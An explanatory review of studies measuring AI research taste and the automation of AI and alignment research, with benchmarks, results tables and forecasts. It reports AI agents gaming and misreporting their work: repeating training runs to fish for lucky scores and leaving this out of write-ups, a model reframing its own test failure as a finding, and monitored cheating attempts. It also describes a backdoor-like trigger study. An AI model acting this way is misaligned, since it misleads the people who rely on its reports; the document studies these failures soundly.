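### Is it taste or optimisation?

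One objection to TasteVal is that it measures skill at improving a number someone else has defined. Each task comes with a quick and reliable score, whereas researchers often have to work out for themselves what to measure.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by withholding the scoring rule on four of the tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had known the scoring rule. Both models usually built their own test. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing what to measure also takes taste, and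 Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at it.

The models' solutions were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions into four classes: "tuned" (an existing recipe with adjusted settings), "composed" (a new combination of published parts), "modified" (a change to the structure of at least one part) and "invented" (a part new to the literature). None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs.

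However, the experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Five days with one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent a method, so TasteVal can't show whether models are worse at inventing than people. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that progress so far has come from "shallow and moderate optimization", and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

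The objection is therefore right about strategic taste, which TasteVal doesn't test, but it is too strong if it means that the models showed no taste. Choosing which experiment to spend two of the 40 hours on requires judging what is worth pursuing before the result is known. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often did little more than try different settings on their first working solution, and o1's multiplier was only 0.07.

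Part of this skill is predicting how experiments will turn out, because a researcher can skip an experiment whose result is predictable. Jaffe and Sherburn had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs. Assuming that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. No forecaster could get the error below about 0.21, because scores vary randomly between runs. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures.

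The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Skipping repeats may do little harm when the scores are as reliable as TasteVal's, but it could produce false findings in research with noisier results.

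### Ranking their own experiments

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), models also choose the question. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments that would show whether a direction deserved more work, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. The model set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were.

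Separate agents then attempted every experiment, including the ones ranked last. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because even the experiments the model would have turned down have outcomes. Three AI auditors judged the results.

Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. About two-thirds of all the experiments that ran built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. The models also tended to choose similar experiments. One paper contained an argument that its method was correct, and the four larger models all began with the same check of that argument, whether they worked alone or in teams.

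The models' rankings added little. A model's top choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first was the favourite only 3 percentage points less often than the top choice (95% interval for the difference, −8 to 15). In nearly half the cases the two were the same experiment.

The models may still have taste, since they may produce their best idea first. But the experiments they wrote first were also the most obvious. Models given only the paper listed 61% of these first experiments as natural follow-ups, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The auditors also favoured obvious follow-ups, so they and the models may simply share that preference.

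The top choices were also safer, passing their thresholds 47% of the time, compared with 29% for the last choices. A model that favors experiments likely to pass may miss the most informative ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter thresholds, and only 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A high pass rate could therefore reflect either good foresight or easy thresholds.

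The models' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often other experiments had passed. But a fresh copy of the same model, given just the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well, so reading the code and searching the literature didn't measurably improve the agent's forecasts.

Models supplied all the ratings in this study, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. The agents knew that every experiment would be run, so they may have put less effort into their rankings than they would have with a limited budget. The study did not compare the agents with people, who may be no better at this, since the experts in Si and colleagues' study showed almost no ability to tell which ideas would work.

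### Designing a study and choosing its question

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, separated the choice of a question from the design of a study to answer it. In their test, SnyderBench, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. As examples of good taste, the models received summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser.

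Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach us more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answer.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have won most of their comparisons on design. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of them, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news report on the test (杨, 2026). Early models typically compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although the two groups may differ in many other ways. The newer models look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines who is affected.

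Better experimental design did not bring better questions, and most models still lost the comparisons on choice of question. 杨 reports that no model from before 2026 won more than half of these comparisons, and that only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead of Snyder. None of OpenAI's models reached 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some less capable models.

But the human graders didn't consistently agree about the quality of the questions, so it isn't clear that anyone can measure it here. Hall and Myers suggest that quality may not be a meaningful concept for questions in political science, or that people may value a question partly because another person asked it. The graders didn't know who had asked each question, so the second explanation works only if they could guess. If all the graders had chosen at random, each side would have won about half the time, so the models' losses suggest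 that the graders, perhaps mainly the AI ones, shared some preference.

The comparison was also uneven. Snyder's papers were highly cited ones from a career of several decades, whereas each model's 15 proposals were not selected in any such way. This probably hurt the models most on the choice of question. They may have had an advantage on design, because Snyder's designs had to work with the records that existed, while nobody tried to carry out the models' proposals. The AI-written ideas in Si and colleagues' study also looked better than the human ones until researchers carried them out.

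### Comparing proposals with what a field did next

Another way to judge a choice of question is to see whether researchers in the field later studied it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to AI agents, which searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. It compared these proposals with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

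A language model judged whether a proposal and a paper agreed on each of five parts of an idea, including the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so rarer matches count for more. In machine learning systems, for example, 28% of papers match another on the problem, which gives a weight of 1.8, and 4% match on the approach, which gives 4.6. The score is the weighted share of the human papers' parts that at least one proposal matches. Human papers compared with one another score only 11% to 14%, which Zhong and colleagues use as the human level.

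On average, the agents reached 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on a similar measure of which papers they cited. Part of the gap comes from the set-up. In the main test each group had 300 proposals, while one area had 5,188 human papers, so a human paper had many more chances of a match. Increasing the number of proposals up to 17-fold raised the scores, but they levelled off well below the human level. The people who wrote the 2026 papers could also respond to new results and to each other, which the agents could not.

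A bigger problem is that matching the field doesn't show that a model has good ideas. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest. None of the six is among the strongest models available, so the 18% is weak evidence of what the best ones can do.

The reviews are more informative. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half papers from 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest on expected success, so they were probably not good ideas that the field had overlooked. But the reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores.

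Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding the problems a field works on than at turning them into concrete approaches, roughly the opposite of what Hall and Myers found. The results probably differ because the studies used different measures. An approach can differ from every published one and still be excellent, so it could win on SnyderBench but would count as a miss in IdeaTaste. People also match each other much less often on approaches than on problems. Relative to how often people match each other, Llama 4 Scout did about equally badly on every part of an idea, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on approaches and plans than on problems.

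### Whole research projects

When an agent runs a whole project, a mistake in choosing the idea, testing it or interpreting the result can ruin the outcome. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested two models on a project of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times TasteVal's budget, to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. The goal was to match a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

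Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. The figure was 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up entirely. Both were exploiting random variation, which the models in TasteVal had taken too little account of. A person would have to check every result before relying on it.

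Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on descriptions of the human method but still didn't match its results, so finding the right idea is not the only obstacle. The standard was also demanding, because the human method had already succeeded. Many human attempts to invent a training method fail too, and no human team attempted the task with the same budget.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. This pattern fits IdeaTaste better than SnyderBench. In one pilot experiment,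 GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

Newer models still had this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own choices may not help much.

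In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research and had the original authors grade the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both papers. A second model with different software failed in similar ways. Kanke cites the study as a sign that agents are poor at judging when they have enough evidence. The graders had their own answers to the same questions and may have been hard to please. However, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), some of the study's co-authors recorded their predictions before the runs to guard against hindsight. The study shows that agents can fail at this kind of work, but two questions are too few to show how often they do.

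Reports from inside AI companies seem to conflict with these results. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its research, according to the technology news site The Decoder. But Kanke notes that a month earlier METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. Both statements could be true. If a person chooses the problem and an agent then makes 99 choices about what to try next, the person has made 1% of the decisions, but that decision may matter more than all the others.

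### Taste in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters care about research taste because it may determine how quickly AI systems can build better successors. AI companies have a limited supply of chips for experiments, and a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. Some forecasters therefore treat taste as a multiplier on computing power, so that doubling a lab's taste speeds up progress as much as running its experiments twice as fast. If better AI has better taste, and better taste leads to better AI, each improvement can lead to further improvements.

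In the AI Futures Model, this can lead to what its developers call a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of the speed of AI research takes less time than the one before, purely because taste keeps improving. Whether this happens depends largely on how fast taste grows as general AI capability rises. Jaffe and Sherburn measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 points on this index. Under settings that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, taste doubles about every 8 points. If the index rose ten points, taste would grow 4.5-fold at TasteVal's rate and 2.4-fold at Kokotajlo's.

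Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into the model and ran it 10,000 times:

| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The trend since December 2025 continues.
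2. Taste grows as fast with capability in large-scale AI development as it does on TasteVal's small tasks.
3. The parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as the part it measures.
4. Kokotajlo's other settings are right.

The assumption about the unmeasured parts of taste would probably fail first. On SnyderBench, design improved sharply in 2026 but the choice of questions did not, although the test concerned political science and its graders disagreed about questions. Suppose that choosing problems accounts for half of overall taste, so that overall taste doubles when both halves double. If models improve at designing experiments as fast as TasteVal suggests but don't improve at choosing problems, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points, compared with every 8 in Kokotajlo's original forecast, and superintelligence arrives later than he predicted.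 TasteVal's trend makes the date earlier only if the measured part accounts for more than about 58% of taste, or if the rest improves as well.

The next most doubtful assumption is that the trend will continue. It rests on less than a year of data, from models that made progress without new inventions. The 95% interval for the 4.6-point estimate runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the earlier figure of about 8 that the estimate replaced. General capability is also an uncertain predictor of research ability. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

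It is harder to say whether the difference in scale would raise or lower the result. TasteVal's clean scores probably make the models look better than they would on messier work. But hiding the scoring rule reduced the older and newer models' multipliers by similar proportions, so there is no sign yet that messier work slows the trend. Large labs also run many experiments at once, and Jaffe and Sherburn think taste is probably growing faster in that setting than in a series of single experiments.

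They also applied their trend to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep accelerating its own improvement. In that model, progress is self-sustaining only if each extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 0.154 on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated the actual effect at about 0.09, without counting taste. Taste that doubles every 4.6 points makes experimental computing more effective by (ln 2)/4.6, or about 0.151, per point, but this gain is weighted by the share of spending that goes to experiments run by AI. Adding it makes progress self-sustaining across most of the range of settings that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided that AI runs the whole lab. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at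 all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

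## How good is AI judgment in alignment research?

How good AI judgment is depends on whether success on an alignment problem can be measured. For example, researchers can measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees, by challenging the model's correct answers and counting how often it abandons them. The value of a proposal to study how a future AI system might evade the people monitoring it can't be measured this way, because the system doesn't exist yet. Other researchers have to judge it instead.

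AI systems have found better methods than those experienced researchers proposed on tasks that have a score. On tasks without one, models have judged arguments well but have done barely better than chance at judging research proposals.

### Alignment problems with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The stronger model learns from answers that a weak model considers good. The score is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance under ideal training that the strong model recovers. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one could reach 80% with ideal training, a strong model that reaches 75% scores 0.75, because it has recovered 15 of the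 20 percentage points.

Two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then ran experiments and shared their results for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and scored 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which they hadn't used to develop it. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but lowered performance on programming.

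The best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic notes that it tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, but also says the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested for this problem more thoroughly. It covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks.

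The score for each benchmark is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covers, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that covers half the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero overall, which discourages agents from fitting a single test. They used three tests of generalisation:

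| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gains on that benchmark persisted |
| Conversations in which another AI invents new scenarios | The method reduced almost every failure |

These methods clearly did more than fit the quirks of their benchmarks, but they may have harmed the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, though their check could miss drops of up to about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

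They also ran a trial closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on simulated conversations testing all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is more encouraging than the earlier result with Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours trying to raise this score, so 65% probably overstates the improvement.

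### Better taste or more attempts?

To compare AI with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven.

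But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Suppose the scores of human and AI ideas followed the same normal distribution. The best of 150 AI ideas would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four human ideas about 1.0. The agents would win easily without having better taste. Chen and colleagues also say the comparison isn't direct.

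Their other experiment with the human ideas is more informative. They started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so an expert's choice of starting point made little difference here. One reason may be that the agents often arrive at ideas similar to the researchers'. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The agents also got results quickly enough to abandon a poor starting idea within hours.

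Anthropic suggests that having many ideas may make up for a lack of taste if experiments are cheap. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and a computer scored every attempt. Having many ideas helps much less when each takes 100 hours of skilled work to test, as in Si and colleagues' study, and doesn't help at all when there is no way to test them.

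More attempts also produce more lucky results. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the 39 became a reported method. In 26 of them, the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a better score. Epoch AI's agents did the same when they tried to invent a training method.

Both projects tested tactical taste, since people had chosen the problems and the measures of success.

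### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can identify which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Each proposal is for a four-month project, so this mostly tests strategic taste, though the researchers also judged the experimental plans.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship and worked out what questions might have motivated them. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and kept 45 in total. One question was what research would help explain why defences against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and automated and human checks cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.

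Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each one. They also recorded their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of researchers outside that discussion. Guessing would give 50%.

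| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Only confident judgments made after discussion agreed clearly more often than chance. They agreed 68% of the time, about as often as the two NeurIPS committees agreed on which of two papers was better. But this figure comes from 58 comparisons, so it could easily be 12 points too high or too low. The increase from 59% to 68% among confident judgments could also be due to chance, so we don't know how much the discussion contributed.

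For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%. Each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, at least one would have had about an even chance of reaching 60%. Fable 5 probably had some skill, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But both tests used the same 92 pairs, so the second adds little independent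 evidence.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers depends heavily on which pairs are counted:

| Pairs | Researchers | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 | 77% | 60% |
| The 52 without the four most common proposals | 70% | 62% |
| The 74 with proposals for different questions | 76% | 69% |
| The 18 with proposals for the same question | 82% | 31% |

The last two rows show Fable 5's accuracy when it could see the questions. Its overall deficit comes largely from the 18 pairs in the last row, where it usually chose the proposal the researcher liked less.

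### Why researchers disagreed and models erred

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
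| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The two largest causes of disagreement correspond to prediction and valuation. Experiments could in principle settle many of the disagreements about whether a technique will work, but not how much novelty should count compared with feasibility. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear text or gaps in knowledge, which more time and clearer proposals would reduce.

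The models made different mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates of which one a researcher preferred by as much as 25 percentage points, and the models most affected tended to be less accurate. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The instructions said that every proposal did this well enough and that judges should focus on the quality of the idea. Yet when both proposals were for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

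The models also failed to make good use of their own judgments of novelty. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences. But they had almost no consistent relation to the models' own preferences, which followed their ratings of importance instead. The doctors in the Hodgkin's disease study also made poor use of their own ratings. A formula that gave novelty more weight might therefore predict researchers' preferences better than the models do, but it would need testing on new proposals because this pattern came from searching the same 92 pairs.

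Showing the models examples of the researchers' past ratings raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models often picked up crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like.

### Is the comparison fair?

Readers of the announcement objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. The researchers' agreement was close to chance before they talked, so the models may have done worse only because they couldn't debate. The team replied that giving a model more time to reason is a better test than having copies of it imitate a discussion, since a capable model should use the time more efficiently. The team accepted that it would be more precise to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Nobody has yet tested whether models would match those pairs if they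 debated too.

Another objection was that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. Both could do better with more time, so the 17-point gap is weak evidence of how they would compare after a day's work on the same proposals.

The selection of pairs also helped the researchers. Each pair is one that a researcher found easy, and the benchmark leaves out pairs that only a model might have found easy. But the researchers whose agreement produced the 77% figure didn't have to be confident, so the selection helped them less than it may seem. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts their taste.

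Some readers worried that AI companies would use the benchmark to improve their models' research taste in general, including for work that makes AI more powerful. The team answered that nobody knows how far such training would transfer. They argued that if practice on one task without a clear score easily improved performance on others like it, models would probably be much better at all such tasks by now.

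A more basic limitation is that TASTE measures agreement. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the 77% shows how consistent the researchers' judgments are, not whether they are correct. In Si and colleagues' study, experts' ratings of ideas had almost no relation to how the ideas turned out. A model that scored 77% on TASTE could replace a colleague's first opinion of a proposal, but that opinion might be wrong.

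Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind test. In December 2025 they entered two AI-written proposals, which people had picked from a set of 40, in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. The selectors didn't notice that an AI had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last.

All 19 models date from before August 2026. Later models may do better. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, beat Snyder on choice of question. But TASTE is too small to detect a modest improvement.

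### Judging arguments

Some alignment questions, such as what it would mean for an AI to deceive someone, are closer to philosophy than to experimental science. Experts may never agree on the answers, but they can often agree on whether an argument is good. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore had people rate critiques of short texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. The raters scored each critique's strength, correctness, clarity and overall quality, and how central its target was to the text.

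One of the texts claims to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the second premise hides the moral claim, because if all her beliefs are true, her moral beliefs are too. It got between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first, mistaken critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

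The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and makes up 60% of a wider measure, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). Another 20% tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The remaining 20% is 407 questions about decision theory. Epoch AI says these concern situations where an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do.

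In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate the practical maximum at about 91, because human ratings contain noise that no model can predict. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024. Fable 5 already gets 98% of the decision theory questions right.

These results look much better than those on TASTE. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on the argument test is 100 times the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points to the index, so Opus 5's correlation must be at least 0.56. At that level, a model would rank two arguments in the same order as the experts about 69% of the time. On TASTE, Opus 5 agreed with researchers on 51% of pairs.

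Part of the difference may be that a model can judge an argument from the text alone, while a proposal's value depends on how experiments turn out and on what other researchers have already done. But the argument test may also be easier than it looks. Cooper and colleagues warn that the critiques written by models are mostly weak and the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. Cooper also rated nearly all the critiques herself, so much of a model's score reflects how well it agrees with one person.

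Training can improve this kind of judgment, as it did for predicting experimental results and journal tiers. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning brings out models' ability to evaluate conceptual arguments. A judge trained this way could help train other models on questions that have no score.

### Predicting the missing experiments

Published alignment papers offer another way to test taste without human ratings. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (July 2026) gave seven models only the main finding from each of four papers and asked them to predict the researchers' follow-up experiments. This tests tactical taste, because a good researcher has to anticipate objections to a finding and choose experiments that would answer them.

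Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether each proposal matched a hidden experiment. The table shows the average number of hidden experiments that three of the models found when they could make 64 proposals per paper, and the number that at least one tested model found.

| Paper | Hidden experiments | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 8 |
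| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

With 64 proposals per paper, Fable 5 did no better than the older and smaller Sonnet 4.6. But allowing that many proposals rewards a model for listing every possibility, and taste matters most when a researcher can run only a few experiments. With four proposals per paper, Fable 5 found 6.5 of the 36 hidden experiments in total, GPT-5.5 found 6.7 and Sonnet 4.6 found 5.2. At least two in five of GPT-5.5's 16 proposals therefore matched something the researchers had done. With 64 proposals per paper, or 256 in total, GPT-5.5 found only about three times as many experiments.

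The differences between models are small compared with the variation between runs, and four papers are too few for a reliable ranking. A commenter also noticed that the check for whether the models had already seen the papers wrongly flagged two models for a paper that came out after their training data ended. Further checks suggested that prior exposure to the papers had not affected the results.

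A proposal that matches nothing in the paper may still be good. *Conditional Misalignment* showed that a model trained on recipes, including some for poisonous fish dishes, could pass standard safety tests but misbehave when a question mentioned the sea. The models proposing follow-ups had sensible ideas, such as testing how closely related to fish a word must be to trigger the behaviour. The researchers had instead gone on to examine inoculation prompting, which involves telling a model to behave badly during training so that it will behave well without the instruction.

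Five of the seven hidden experiments were about this technique, and no model proposed any of them. Even after seeing one of the five, three leading models only sometimes proposed two of the others, and never proposed the remaining two in 35 attempts. Seeing the connection may have taken unusually good taste, but no researchers took the test, so it's unclear whether other experts would have seen it.

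## How far do the lessons carry over to alignment research?

The studies of expert prediction suggest a short argument that AI can take over alignment researchers' taste:

1. Experts judge inconsistently.
2. Consistent rules and trained models often predict as well as experts do, or better.
3. Alignment researchers are experts of the same kind.
4. AI can therefore take over their taste.

Alignment researchers' judgments are probably inconsistent too, but this claim has less support than it seems to. The researchers certainly disagree with one another. Before discussion, those in TASTE agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. But people who disagree with one another can each be consistent in their own judgments, and a model of the judge improves on an expert by removing his inconsistency with himself. TASTE can't show how large that inconsistency is, because its researchers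 rated a proposal a second time only after discussing it.

The claim about rules and models has good support wherever people can score the predictions. That includes some AI research, since Wen and colleagues' system did at least as well as experts at picking the better of two methods.

The weak point in applying these lessons to alignment is the comparison between alignment researchers and the experts in these studies. Like Goldberg's clinicians, alignment researchers often lack the feedback that sound intuition requires, because they seldom learn whether they were right. This might make their taste easy for a model to match. But Goldberg needed the patients' diagnoses to show that his models matched the clinicians, and no such record will exist for many alignment judgments.

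The conclusion can therefore mean either that AI might make the judgments alignment researchers would have made, or that it might make judgments that are at least as good. The first claim needs only examples of researchers' judgments, and the argument supports it fairly well, but showing the second requires data on how the judgments turned out.

### Which alignment work has outcomes

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. He calls the easiest kind to check "number go up" research, where a measurement settles whether a change helped, as when researchers train a model to be less sycophantic. In ordinary empirical science, researchers also have to decide whether an experiment was worth running and what its result means, but they can test their answers with more experiments. In conceptual research, such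 as working out how a future AI system might become dangerous, people can check the work only by thinking and arguing about it.

Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating science fairly strong, and the record in philosophy, futurism and politics much weaker. He expects most empirical alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. Companies that want AI to do biology will pay for ways to check its work, and alignment researchers could use the same methods, though he warns that these may arrive too late. In a later reply to a reader, he still thought evaluation problems would probably make alignment harder to automate than other fields.

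Most projects include both empirical and conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classifies the design of benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. By this classification, the agents that reduced ten alignment failures in August 2026 automated only the empirical part. Chen and colleagues suggest the same division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

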